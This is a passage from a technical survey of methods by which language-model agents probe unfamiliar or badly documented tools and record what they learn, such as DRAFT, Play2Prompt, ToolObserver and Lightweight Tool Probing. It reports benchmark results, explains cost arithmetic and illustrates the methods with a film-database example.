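The short-term memory contains the full record of the most recent trials, so the model can avoid repeating an error it has just made or follow up on something in a response. It resets after every four trials. The long-term memory lasts for the whole exploration but contains only the earlier requests and whether each one succeeded. The model reads it before each trial, with an instruction to imagine something far from what it has already tried. Each tool, however simple, gets 15 rounds of four trials, or 60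 in total.

Wang and colleagues ran this on 50 real tools, with ChatGPT as the explorer, and had GPT-4 filter out invalid examples. They either showed a model the eight examples closest to each new request or trained a model on all the examples. GPT-4 chose the right tool and arguments for 60.8% of test requests without examples and 76.3% with them. Mistral-7B's score rose from 30.1% to 47.9% with examples and to 76.8% after training.

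The test requests came from the same exploration as the examples, so they probably resemble the examples more than real users' requests would. The scores also measure only whether a call matched the expected one. These limitations make the method look better than it might in use, but a rise of 46.7 percentage points is too large for them to explain fully.

DRAFT, the method that Qu and colleagues propose, puts a number on variety. It divides the work among three roles, each played by a language model:

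- The explorer writes a question with the arguments for a call, and makes the call.
- The analyzer compares the response with the tool's documentation and suggests corrections.
- The rewriter revises the documentation and suggests what to explore next.

Before the explorer makes a call, the software compares the meaning of its question with that of every earlier one, using lists of numbers as Tool-Planner does. On a scale where 1 means the same, the explorer has to write a new question if the similarity to any earlier one is above 0.9:

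maxⱼ sim(qᵢ, qⱼ) < 0.9, for all j < i

New questions aren't always useful, but the rewriter's suggestions help because the rewriter has just read the documentation and can identify what is still missing.

With DRAFT's documentation, GPT-4o called the right film tools in the right order in 88% of tasks, or 84% when DRAFT ran without the similarity limit. With the original documentation, it did so in 71% of tasks using ReAct and 74% using ToolLLM's tree search. On the Spotify tools, DRAFT raised the score from 28% with ReAct to 70%. Tree search reached 65% with the original documentation, so much of that gain was possible without probing. These scores don't measure whether the arguments or the final answer were correct.

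Documentation that GPT-4o revised also helped GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, so a developer could have a strong model probe a tool once and let cheaper models use the result. Hallinan and colleagues' ToolObserver and Mao and colleagues' Lightweight Tool Probing also learn by trying tools, but the choice of what to record matters more in those two methods.

### Working back from a call that succeeded

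*PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has a model find a working tool call before writing a question that the response answers. The model looks for arguments that work, reading the response or error message after each attempt. If `person_credits(5120)` returns 14 entries, for example, the question could be how many credits person 5120 has. A model that starts with the question may write one that the tool can't answer, or fail to turn it into a valid call.

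The method then prefers questions that are hard for the model that will later use the tool. It scores each example as

R = R_q − P

where R_q is a rating from 1 to 3 for how clear the question is and how well it fits the call. P is how well the other model does on the question with only the original documentation, which can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A clear question that the model gets wrong scores 3 and one that it gets right scores 2. Questions of the first kind expose what the documentation fails to explain. The danger is that a question may be hard because it is faulty, and the only protection against this is R_q, a rating from the same small model that wrote the question.

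In each round, the model revises its best examples, and the software keeps the highest-scoring ones. The model then rewrites the documentation in the same way, and the software keeps the versions that lead to the most correct answers on the examples. Both searches end after a preset number of rounds.

In one case, the documentation listed two required arguments, `start_date` and `end_date`, but the tool took `from` and `to`, and both were optional. The contradictory errors confused the model at first. It then found that it could answer some questions without giving dates, and eventually worked out the right names. A method that accepts the first working call could have stopped when a call without dates worked, and its record would not have included how to specify a date.

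Fang and colleagues tested the method on executable functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Average accuracy rose from 85.9% to 92.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 92.4% to 94.9% for GPT-4o. When they removed each parameter description with a probability of one half, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and probing raised it to 87.3%. This result is better evidence about badly documented arguments than Shi and colleagues provide, although the model still had the argument names and a general description of each function.

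Preferring hard questions added only a little. On StableToolBench, a more stable version of ToolBench, the whole method raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 55.8% to 62.2%. Without the preference for hard questions, the rate was 60.7%.

The method fails if an argument is a long identifier or an access token that only another tool can supply, because trial and error will not produce one. For example, the method could not probe Spotify's album tool. Shi and colleagues' second pass solves this problem, and a developer could combine the two approaches by first finding the helper tools and then searching for varied and difficult calls.

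### Training a model to explore

All of these methods give the model a procedure for exploring. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explore without being given a particular task. They used three text-based simulations, in which the agent does household chores, runs science experiments or crafts objects. The simulations pose a problem similar to that of collections of web tools, because the agent doesn't know which actions are valid or what they do.

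To measure exploration, the researchers made a list of M checkpoints for each simulation, such as rooms the agent can enter, objects it can find and actions that work. Coverage is the share it discovers:

coverage = (checkpoints discovered) / M

They gave each agent up to 100 steps to explore, with no task to complete, and let it stop earlier if it thought it was finished. The agent wrote a summary of what it had learned. To see whether the summaries were any use, the researchers gave them to Qwen3-4B and measured how its success on real tasks changed:

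| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 points |

Agents that explored poorly did worse than agents that did not explore at all. Ordinary training made exploration poorer, because it rewards an agent only for finishing a task. In one run, a model trained this way ended its exploration after looking at the room once. Its summary was a list of general facts about households, which it could have written without looking.

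Ye and colleagues therefore rewarded coverage directly. The model makes several attempts to explore the same simulation, and each attempt gets an advantage

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where R is its coverage. Training makes attempts with above-average coverage more likely. The researchers mixed these with ordinary task attempts, using five task attempts for every exploration.

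Across the three simulations, Qwen3-4B completed an average of 73.9% of tasks after training on tasks alone. Mixed training raised this to 77.2%, and exploring before each task raised it further, to 79.5%. More than half of the total gain therefore did not depend on exploring before the task. Exploring first did not help the model trained only on tasks, which then completed 73.5%.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, covered almost 90% of the checkpoints without this training, so current leading models may not need it. To train a small model on real tools, a developer would first need a list of checkpoints. Ye and colleagues could extract theirs from the internal state of the simulations. Nobody has such a list for an undocumented tool, but a developer could write one for a few well-understood tools and hope the habit carries over to others.

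### Breadth or depth

A model with a fixed number of calls can use them to try many tools or to study a few thoroughly. Trying all the tools first clearly helps when they depend on one another, since each one that works may make others usable. It also takes far fewer calls than simulated trial and error, which could make 25,680 calls to the 107 ToolFlow tools at 60 trials per tool and up to four calls per trial.

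There is the same choice within a single tool, where breadth means trying different uses and depth means following up on what earlier calls revealed. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each kind of memory and training Llama-2-7B on the resulting examples:

| Exploration | Correct calls |
|---|---|
| Full method | 73.3% |
| Without long-term memory, which adds breadth | 59.7% |
| Without short-term memory, which adds depth | 53.9% |
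| Without responses from the tool | 50.5% |

Both kinds of memory matter. With the full method, the model asked a weather forecast tool about 16 different attributes, including humidity, visibility and the time of sunset. Without short-term memory, it mostly asked for the weather in general, because it could not build on the details in earlier responses. It also kept specifying the time as a day of the week, which the tool doesn't accept. The share of successful trials fell from 78.3% to 51.7% without short-term memory. Without long-term memory, the model repeated itself, and only 71.7% of its trials covered a distinct combination of place, time and attribute.

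How much depth a tool needs depends on how regular it is. Suppose that a share q of the records in a database behave unusually. If the model picks n records at random, the chance that it sees at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a tool gives the running time of one film in ten in seconds instead of minutes, a single probe has a 10% chance of turning up such a film. Five probes have a 41% chance, and it takes 22 to reach 90%. The model also has to notice that a running time of 7,080 can't be in minutes. A tool that always returns the same format needs far fewer probes.

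A sensible order is to get one working call from every tool, then probe further where a wrong assumption would do the most damage. In the film task, that tool is `film_details`, because the answer depends on comparing the running times it returns. It is also easy to probe, since one call to `person_credits` supplies 14 valid identifiers. The search tool needs a few probes with common names to show what happens when several people match.

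### When to stop

Shi and colleagues stop at the first program that runs, which leaves most of a tool's behaviour unexplored. A fixed budget of 60 trials is more thorough but wastes calls on simple tools. Qu and colleagues instead stop when the documentation barely changes from one round to the next. They measure this as

Δ = (sim(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁) + BLEU(tᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)) / 2

where tᵢ is the documentation after round i, sim compares the meaning of two versions, and BLEU measures how many short sequences of words they share. The process ends when Δ is above 0.75, or after five rounds. If two versions have a similarity of 0.95 and a BLEU score of 0.5, Δ is 0.725 and the model continues. With a BLEU score of 0.6, Δ is 0.775 and it stops.

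Stopping early saved calls and improved results. When Qu and colleagues ran all five rounds for every tool, GPT-4o's score on the film tasks fell from 88% to 80%. Scores generally rose over the first few rounds and then declined, perhaps because later revisions added redundant details.

However, this rule can stop the process too early. DRAFT makes one new probe per round, and if that probe only confirms what the documentation already explains, the text hardly changes and the process may stop, even if the rest of the documentation is wrong. If the first few films have their running times in minutes, for example, the documentation could give the unit as minutes and never change again.

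Ye and colleagues found that stopping exploration too soon can do harm. When they limited it to ten steps, the summaries lowered Qwen3-4B's success, even when they came from the model trained to explore. The ten-step figure comes from a simulated house and doesn't transfer to database calls. But a model that has made only one or two calls should probably record what it saw as an observation, such as "returned 118 for one film", rather than as a rule.

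A more direct way to decide when to stop probing is to test the model's understanding by having it predict each response before it sends the probe, including the fields, the units and roughly how many results there will be. A wrong prediction gives it something to investigate, but once several varied predictions in a row are right, further probes are unlikely to teach it much. None of the five methods does this, although Fang and colleagues come close by keeping the questions that another model gets wrong.

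### How to test error cases

Most of these methods treat errors as obstacles on the way to a working call. Shi and colleagues' procedure stores only the call that worked, so a model that relies on the record has no example of a failure. This matters especially for programs. If the search in the six-line film program finds nobody and returns an empty list, the program stops with an error about list positions. If the tool returns the closest match, the program continues with the wrong person.

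A model can find out by provoking errors on purpose. For the film database, a few calls would cover the likely cases:

| Probe | What the model learns |
|---|---|
| `search_person` with a made-up name | whether no match produces an empty list, an error or the closest name |
| `search_person` with a very common name | whether it returns everyone who matches, and in what order |
| `person_credits` for an actor with hundreds of roles | whether the list stops at some length without a warning |
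| `film_details` with a `film_id` of −1 | how the tool reports an identifier that doesn't exist |
| `film_details` with a word as the `film_id` | whether the error message explains what the tool expects |
| any tool without a supposedly required argument | whether the argument really is required |

Changing one thing at a time helps, because many tools give the same error for different mistakes. In the household simulation that Ye and colleagues used, every invalid action gets the reply "Nothing happens". One agent tried to cool a mug with the fridge when the agent was not next to the fridge. The command was correct, but the agent kept repeating it from the wrong place until its 100 steps ran out. An agent that had explored beforehand knew that it had to be next to an object to use it, and finished the task in seven steps.

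Training to explore made this kind of failure less common. In failed tasks, models trained only on tasks repeated an action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. Models trained on both tasks and exploration repeated an action 24.9% of the time and recovered from an error 20.1% of the time.

An error may also be unrelated to the arguments. The service may be down, or the model may have made too many calls in a short time. Before the model records that a tool rejects a value, it should repeat the failed call and then retry one that worked earlier. If the earlier call now fails too, the value was probably not the cause.

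A model can safely make deliberately wrong calls to a film database that only returns data. With a tool like `delete_film`, a call that the model expects to fail may succeed. For example, leaving out the `film_id` could delete every film instead of producing a helpful error message. The model should therefore make such calls only in a sandbox.

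## Recording what was learned and giving it back to the model

When an agent finishes a task, the responses it collected disappear from its context. If it found that `film_details` gives some running times in seconds and that finding isn't stored, the next agent will either have to discover it again or get the wrong film.

A developer can keep what the model learned about a tool in three places. They could rewrite the documentation to include a warning that a few running times are in seconds. They could store the raw responses, which would include two film records, one with a running time of 118 and one with 7,080. Or they could train the model on runs that handle both units correctly, which would put the knowledge in its weights. The methods also differ in supervision, meaning how much they depend on correct answers or on someone checking the results.

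### Condensing documentation that already exists

The simplest method improves the documentation without exploring the tool. *EASYTOOL* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT to do this in two stages. ChatGPT first reduces each tool's documentation to a short description of what the tool does, leaving out web addresses and other clutter. It then writes a scenario with example arguments, such as looking up product 1954 on eBay in Germany. The software runs the tool with these arguments to check that they work.

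The average length of ToolBench documentation fell from 2,530 tokens to 748. On the two hardest groups of ToolBench tasks, GPT-4 with ToolLLM's tree search satisfactorily answered 70.0% of requests, up from 46.0% with the original text. The rate rose from 15.0% to 52.8% for ChatGPT and from zero to 37.3% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. GPT-4 judged the answers, but errors in its judgments are unlikely to explain gains this large.

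EasyTool needs no answers to the tasks, but Fang and colleagues point out that it needs documentation and labelled examples from other tools. It can't add facts that the documentation lacks. If the documentation doesn't give the unit of a running time, the short version of the documentation won't include it, and the test call only confirms that the example arguments are valid.

### How ToolObserver revises documentation

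ToolObserver, which Hallinan and colleagues introduced with OpaqueToolsBench in February 2026, can start with no documentation. It learns from an agent's attempts at whole tasks, which can reveal how tools behave together, whereas DRAFT and Play2Prompt explore each tool separately before any task begins. *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a post from Samaya AI, where the lead researcher did this work, gives an example from finance. An agent may get a company's revenue from two tools, one returning the figure as reported and the other a standardised version. Each number looks fine alone, and the mismatch appears only in a task that uses both.

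The method has two modes. Offline mode is for a fixed set of tools that many tasks share:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks with the current documentation, and the software records its reasoning, calls and responses.
2. The software splits these records into batches of ten. For each batch, a second model, the editor, reads the records together with the correct answers or a score, and proposes new descriptions of the tools.
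3. The editor merges the proposals, keeping patterns that appear in several batches and dropping those that appear in only one or two.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again with the new descriptions.

If Dₖ is the documentation after round k and Tₖ is the set of records from that round, then

Tₖ = Attempt(tasks, Dₖ₋₁)

Dₖ = Edit(Tₖ, Dₖ₋₁)

Hallinan and colleagues ran three rounds. The merge protects against accidents in a single batch, but not against a mistake the editor makes in most batches.

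Online mode is for a single task with unfamiliar tools. The agent attempts the task, the editor uses the calls and responses to revise the documentation, and the agent tries again. This stops when the editor has nothing to change or after ten rounds. The editor never sees the correct answer, so it can use an error message to fix a description but may not notice when an attempt only appears to succeed.

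### Results with anonymised functions

In the first of OpaqueToolsBench's three settings, Hallinan and colleagues took 150 simple tasks from the BFCL benchmark, such as computing the area of a polygon, and replaced the function names with labels like `function_1`. In the hardest version, they also removed every description and parameter name. ToolObserver ran in online mode in this setting.

With GPT-5 as the agent, ToolObserver reached an accuracy of 0.80 in the hardest version, compared with 0.44 for Play2Prompt. Play2Prompt also used about 1.7 million tokens for exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it tested hundreds of functions whether or not a task needed them. When the functions had descriptions but no parameter names, the OpenAI models at first solved no tasks because they kept calling functions without arguments. ToolObserver raised accuracy to 0.86, close to the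 0.95 that agents reached with the full original documentation.

EasyTool scored zero in both versions. Once the functions had parameter names, it scored 0.75 with GPT-5, because the names gave it information it could use.

ToolObserver had an advantage in this comparison because it practised on the same task that the researchers then scored. After a successful call, an editor can describe that call even if it can describe little else about the function. The learned descriptions fit this explanation, since ToolObserver's were more useful for the task but less accurate than Play2Prompt's. In the hardest version, the descriptions GPT-5 wrote with ToolObserver had a similarity of 0.44 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, against 0.51 for Play2Prompt's. The difference in task scores, 0.80 against 0.44, therefore probably overstates ToolObserver's lead for someone who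 wants to reuse the documentation on other tasks.

### Results in chess and search

The other two settings use offline mode and tools that are hard to describe even with full access to them. In chess, the agent chooses one of several engines at each turn, and the engine picks the move. One set has four engines, each playing well in one phase of the game and at random in the others. The other has three engines of different strengths. For supervision, the editor receives a score from the chess program Stockfish for the position after ten moves, instead of a correct answer.

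In the search setting, the agent has nine unlabelled search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection, and must answer questions that can take dozens of searches. A second version adds a tool that searches the whole collection. The editor learned from 83 questions, and the researchers tested the agent on 747 others.

These are the results with GPT-5:

| Setting | Original documentation | ToolObserver | Correct documentation |
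|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, four phases: best engine chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, three strengths: best engine chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Search, nine tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Search, nine tools and a general one: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

Play2Prompt did worse than ToolObserver in all four rows, but ToolObserver's own gains are mostly small. With the general search tool, it answered about two more questions out of 747, which could easily be chance. In the other search version, it closed most of the gap to perfect documentation, but even perfect documentation added only 4.4 points there.

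The largest gain was with the four chess engines. The agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, rose from 728 to 1,020. By the standard Elo formula, a player 292 points stronger than an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−292/400)) ≈ 0.84

so the improved agent would take about 84% of the points against its earlier self. With correct documentation it reached 1,411.

The set with three strengths should be the easiest, because the agent only has to find the strongest engine and keep using it. Yet it chose that engine 29.1% of the time, less than the 33% expected from random choice. Its rating still rose from 1,572 to 1,756. Hallinan and colleagues argue that counting only the best choices is too strict, since the middle engine is good enough to beat weaker opponents. That is a fair point about the rating, but the learned descriptions show that the editor mistook a difference in strength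 for one in style. It described the weakest engine as good at decisive attacks and the strongest as good at careful defence. The merge prompt's instruction not to name other tools in the final descriptions may have contributed, because it is hard to record that one engine is the strongest without comparing it with the others.

The editor also got one of the four phase engines backwards. The opening engine plays strong moves only in the opening and random moves after that, but the learned description recommends it for simplified positions, "especially endgames". The descriptions of the other three mention roughly the right phase but attribute the random moves to things like passivity or overreaching. An agent that reads such descriptions can't tell which parts are wrong.

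### Documentation that suits one model

Even accurate documentation may not help every model equally. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 17 kinds of information in the documentation of 24,955 tools, including parameter types, usage examples and return formats. They added or removed one kind at a time and measured how often agents completed office tasks. Each change moved the success rate by an average of 6.34 percentage points.

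Whether a kind of information helped or hurt often depended on the model. Removing the labels on optional parameters made GPT-4o and GLM-5 worse but raised the success of Claude Haiku 4.5 by 7.5 points. Twelve of the 17 kinds of information helped one of these models and hurt another. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and Qu and colleagues found that documentation revised by GPT-4o also helped other models. Still, a developer who changes the model should test the documentation again.

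Lu and colleagues' DocsChisel tailors tool documentation to one agent. It runs tasks with known correct results, then has a model read the failed runs and add, remove or rewrite parts of each tool's documentation. It keeps the version that does best on separate tasks. This takes an average of 12.65 minutes per tool. DocsChisel nearly doubled the success rate compared with the original documentation, but like ToolObserver's offline mode, it needs correct results to learn from.

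Further rounds of revision may add little. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that in a commercial product, most of the available improvement came from one rewrite based on cases where the model had chosen the wrong tool. That study measured only tool choice, however. ToolObserver with GPT-5 took an average of 3.44 rounds to learn how to call an undocumented function.

### Keeping the responses themselves

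Every rewrite requires a model to decide what a response means, and it can decide wrongly. Lightweight Tool Probing, which Mao and colleagues published in November 2026, avoids this by storing the responses as they are. It works like this:

1. Before any task, the model reads the tools' descriptions and schemas and sets itself goals, such as finding out what must happen before a call works. It pursues them in 80 episodes, each starting from a fresh sandbox.
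2. The software stores the results as records of the form (f, c, r, δ), where f is the tool, c the call, r the response and δ a short description that the model writes. The software uses δ only to find the record later.
3. The software freezes this collection, called the evidence bank, before the first task.
4. At every step of a task, the software looks through the records for the tools currently available and ranks them by how many words they share with the conversation. It adds up to three excerpts to the context, with a total limit of 1,800 characters and a warning that their values come from the sandbox.

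In the film task, an excerpt might show that `film_details` responses have a `runtime` field. The agent can then write a program with the right field name on the first attempt. It still gets the `film_id` values from the live database, since those in the excerpt may not exist there. To check that agents were not relying on old identifiers, Mao and colleagues replaced every identifier in a bank with a new name. Success on 200 file-system tasks changed by only half a point.

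The model receives neither solutions nor feedback on whether it completed a task. But the method requires a resettable sandbox and usable schemas, so it has not been tested under the conditions in which EasyTool scored zero.

The selection rules also exclude some of what the probes found. The software picks at most one record per tool at each step, so the agent never sees the film with a running time of 118 next to the one with 7,080. It also leaves out errors and empty responses, to avoid showing the agent a failed call, so the agent can't learn from the bank what `search_person` returns when it finds nobody. A sentence in the documentation could cover both gaps.

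### Results of Lightweight Tool Probing

Mao and colleagues tested the method on the same 800 BFCL tasks as their coverage scores. These tasks keep their normal documentation, unlike those in OpaqueToolsBench. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they compared it with adapted versions of other methods, including Gecko, which tries out calls in a simulation first:

| Method | Tasks completed | Tokens, relative to no added help |
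|---|---|---|
| No added help | 41.75% | 1.00 |
| Play2Prompt | 46.13% | 2.31 |
| EasyTool | 48.38% | 2.02 |
| Gecko | 48.38% | 5.21 |
| Lightweight Tool Probing | 49.75% | 1.09 |

The improvement over no help is well supported. In three repeated runs with a new bank, success rose by an average of 6.29 points, and it rose by 6.17 points on 400 tasks written after the paper's submission. Other models gained less, with GLM-5.3 improving by 4.50 points and Qwen3.5-397B by 1.63 (13 of 800 tasks). On AppWorld, DeepSeek's success rose from 13.33% to 20.85%.

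The lead over EasyTool is much less certain. It is 11 tasks out of 800, and a gap at least that large would appear about 47% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Two further runs were also inconclusive. However, EasyTool used far more tokens to reach a similar success rate.

EasyTool does well here because BFCL's documentation already explains what the functions do and which arguments they take. A model can turn that into clear instructions and examples without learning anything new about the tools. Although EasyTool is meant to shorten documentation, it uses more tokens here, probably because BFCL's descriptions are already short and the added scenarios lengthen the context, which the agent rereads at every step.

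### What part of the bank helps

Mao and colleagues also changed what the software took from the bank while keeping everything else the same. They trimmed each kind of text to the same number of tokens:

| Text added for DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.04% |
| Calls without their responses | 36.42% |
| The tools' documentation, repeated | 38.69% |
| Raw responses with their calls | 40.00% |
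| Faithful summaries of the responses | 40.17% |
| Usage instructions based on the responses | 40.56% |

The rows for documentation and usage instructions average two runs and the others average three, so small differences mean little. The calls alone did not help, which suggests that agents benefit from seeing what tools return.

Summaries and usage instructions did as well as raw responses, so the results don't show that raw storage raises accuracy. Its advantage is that no model has to reread and rewrite the bank. In the full system, which had its own layout and a limit on characters instead of tokens, raw records beat summaries by 4.54 points, but the two also differed in layout. Brief notes that the model wrote while it was still probing did much worse, scoring 7.3 points below raw records with Qwen3-8B. It is apparently better to write summaries afterwards, with the full responses at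 hand.

The bank kept 83% of its benefit when the model probed randomly chosen functions without setting goals. Covering many tools mattered more than exploring carefully. With half the usual number of episodes, a bank spread over all eight groups of tools led to 41.0% success, compared with 38.0% for a bank that covered only four groups.

### Records of solved tasks

A store can also hold whole solutions. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes KATE, a method that stores the correct sequences of calls for past tasks. When a user makes a request, KATE finds similar past requests and adds their solutions to the context. It also samples several possible next steps and has the model choose among them. Together, these two techniques raised Qwen3-8B's success on BFCL from about 33% to 46%. The method needs a supply of correct solutions, so it suits a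 company with logs of work that people have checked.

Hao and colleagues compared complete solutions with summaries of them and again found little difference. General scripts for a whole type of request helped less, perhaps because the model first had to identify the type correctly.

Storing only the order of the tools is less useful still. H-EPM suggests tools based on the tool sequences of past successes, but Hwang and colleagues found that suggesting tools at random kept most of the benefit. They then used the same past runs to write short advice about what to do in a given situation. This advice helped all three models more than the sequences did and required almost no extra model calls. A record for the film database should therefore explain that a search can return several people and that the agent should check which one directed films, since knowing that `person_credits` usually follows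 `search_person` adds little.

### Spreading the cost of preparation

Building the first bank for Lightweight Tool Probing took 8.18 million tokens. This is a fixed cost, so it matters less as more tasks use the bank. If F is the cost of preparation, N the number of tasks and c the cost of running one task, the total per task is

F/N + c

Over the 800 BFCL tasks, preparation comes to 8,180,000 / 800 = 10,225 tokens per task. A task without added help used about 135,000 tokens, so preparation added less than 8%. For other numbers of tasks, the same bank would cost:

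| Tasks that use the bank | Preparation tokens per task | Compared with running one task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 818,000 | 6 times as much |
| 100 | 81,800 | 61% |
| 800 | 10,225 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 818 | less than 1% |

The figure of 1.09 times the tokens therefore holds only for a set of tasks about this large. For ten tasks, the total would be roughly seven times the tokens used without a bank.

The same arithmetic shows when the bank becomes cheaper than EasyTool. In one of the later comparisons, the bank cost 5.14 million tokens to build. EasyTool then used about 158,000 tokens per task and Lightweight Tool Probing about 105,000. The saving of 53,000 per task pays for the bank after

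5,140,000 / 53,000 ≈ 97 tasks

These totals leave out the work of building a sandbox, which for a company's own systems could easily cost more than the tokens.

### Training on runs that used the bank

Knowledge in the weights takes up no space in the context. To test this kind of storage, Mao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempt 400 BFCL tasks with and without the bank. They kept the 127 tasks that it solved both ways, and trained smaller models on one set of runs or the other. The trained models then did 400 different tasks with no bank:

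| Model | Before training | Trained on ordinary runs | Trained on runs with the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.50% | 22.75% | 30.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.25% | 34.00% | 42.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.75% | 48.50% | 52.75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.25% | 31.25% | 42.00% |

Models trained on runs with the bank scored 4.25 to 10.75 points higher than models trained on runs without it, though both sets were successful runs on the same tasks. The benefit seems to come from the teacher's actions in those runs, because removing the excerpts from the training text while keeping the actions hardly changed the results.

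This approach needs more supervision than the bank itself, because it requires a stronger model as a teacher and a reliable check of which runs succeeded. After training, giving the models their own banks lowered success by 3 to 5 points for three of the four and raised it by only half a point for the fourth. Mao and colleagues suggest that the models already knew most of what the excerpts contained, so the extra text mainly interfered.

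The training and test tasks used the same collection of tools, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would handle new ones better. Details are also harder to store in weights than general skill. *ParaTool* (2026) notes that models trained on tool use still rely on documentation in the context for the specifics of tools they have seen before. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which converts a document into a small change to a model's weights, reports that models still generally do better with the text in context. Training makes more sense for a catalogue of tools that seldom changes. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes small models that learn a fixed industrial catalogue so that developers can leave the schemas out of the prompt.

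### ToolMaster trains the habit of trying tools

A developer can also train a model to test unfamiliar tools, without storing facts about any particular tool. Gao, Huang and colleagues did this with ToolMaster in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (January 2026).

They first had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solve tasks in two phases. In the trial phase, it calls tools with sample inputs to see how they behave. In the execution phase, it uses what it found to do the task, and corrects its mistakes along the way. The researchers kept the runs that succeeded and contained real trials, and trained smaller models to imitate them. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model practises on further tasks and receives the reward

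R = R_format + R_correct

R_format is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. R_correct is 1 if another model judges that the answer resolves the request and 0 if it doesn't. People provide no answers at this stage, so the reliability of the training depends on the judging model.

In one example, the agent has to identify somebody's sibling and compare the length of the sibling's first name with that of another person's. The trained model first tries the name-extraction tool on the names in the question. The tool works, and the model goes on to solve the task. A model trained with a different method, ToolRL, starts with the family-relationship tool and passes it a nonexistent argument called `output_format`. It gets a series of errors and stops without solving the task.

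On StableToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B passed 43.4% of tasks before training and 66.4% after. When the training runs contained no trials or self-correction, it reached 61.5%, so these behaviours accounted for about five points of the 23-point gain. On film tasks with tools from outside the training data, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 69% to 86%, but the newer Qwen3-8B rose only from 79% to 82%.

ToolMaster's model discards what it has learned after each task, so it has to repeat its trials on the next one. If it gets a thousand questions about the same film database, it has to rediscover the field names for each question. On StableToolBench, Qwen2.5-7B made an average of 5.78 calls per task after training, compared with 2.71 before. Gao and colleagues also warn that a model that habitually tries unknown tools could change real data, and they recommend a sandbox or strict safeguards where mistakes would have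 serious consequences.

### Which methods need correct answers

Tool learning is unsupervised if no person supplies correct answers or checks what the model concludes. Few of these methods fully meet that description:

| Method | What it stores | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | shorter documentation | existing documentation and labelled examples from other tools |
| DRAFT, Play2Prompt | rewritten documentation | tool responses and a model's assessment of them |
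| ToolObserver, online | rewritten documentation | tool responses during the task itself |
| ToolObserver, offline | rewritten documentation | tool responses, with correct answers or a score |
| DocsChisel | documentation for one agent | failed runs, with correct results |
| Lightweight Tool Probing | raw responses | tool responses in a sandbox |
| KATE | solutions to past tasks | correct sequences of calls |
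| Training on runs with the bank | changed weights | a stronger model's runs, with a check of success |
| ToolMaster | changed weights | a stronger model's runs and a model's verdict on answers |

DRAFT, Play2Prompt, ToolObserver's online mode and Lightweight Tool Probing don't need people to supply correct answers, but they can still store false information, such as the wrong unit or a misleading instruction that an outsider planted in a response. Correct answers help only if the model can identify which tool caused a failure. In the chess experiment, the editor received a score for every attempt and still got the opening engine backwards.

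### Choosing a store

A large bank isn't worth building for a single task or a handful. The agent can instead revise its notes as it goes, as in ToolObserver's online mode, or a developer can use a model trained to try tools first. Building the first bank took as many resources as running about 60 ordinary tasks, so preparation becomes worthwhile somewhere in the hundreds of tasks. A system with only three tools, like the film database, needs far fewer probes, so preparation would be worthwhile for fewer tasks.

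If the tools change often, the store has to be easy to correct. A person can edit a sentence of documentation in a minute. For a bank, Mao and colleagues suggest probing only the affected group of tools again, though they did not test this. One group is an eighth of the bank, so probing it again would take about a million tokens at the rate used to build the first bank. Weights are the hardest to correct because the developer needs new successful runs and another round of training.

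The choice between training and context also depends on access to the weights. A developer who uses a leading commercial model through its maker's servers usually can't retrain it freely, so the knowledge has to go in the context. Training is worth considering for a small open model with a stable set of tools, since 127 successful runs were enough for large gains. After training, the developer should test whether the bank still helps and leave it out if it doesn't.

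Documentation and raw responses also work well together. For `film_details`, a developer could keep one real response to show the field names and add a note that most running times are in minutes but some are in seconds. The note should include the number of films the model checked and links to the two responses it is based on, so that a person or another model can verify it.

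## When what the model learned is wrong, out of date or ignored

A model that has tried a tool can still be wrong about it. It may have learned something false from the probe, the tool may have changed since, or the model may have the right information in its context and not use it.

### When a successful call teaches something false

Suppose a model probes `person_credits` with the identifier of a director who has never acted. The response lists 20 films, all of which she directed. The model notes that the tool "returns the films a person directed" and leaves the role filter out of its later programs. Ana Reyes directed 12 films and acted in two others, so for her the program compares 14 films. If one of the two she only acted in is longer than any she directed, the agent names it as her longest film. The program is a false success, caused by a wrong conclusion the model drew from an accurate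 probe response.

The trouble is that two explanations fit the response. Either the tool lists only directed films, or it lists every credit and this person has only directed. Several checks would separate them:

- **Choose a case where the explanations disagree.** Clint Eastwood starred in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, but Sergio Leone directed it. If the film is in Eastwood's list, the note is wrong.
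- **Ask a second tool.** If `film_details` names the director, the model can look up a few films from the list and compare.
- **Look for fields that never vary.** A field called `role` that contains "director" 20 times suggests that other values exist.

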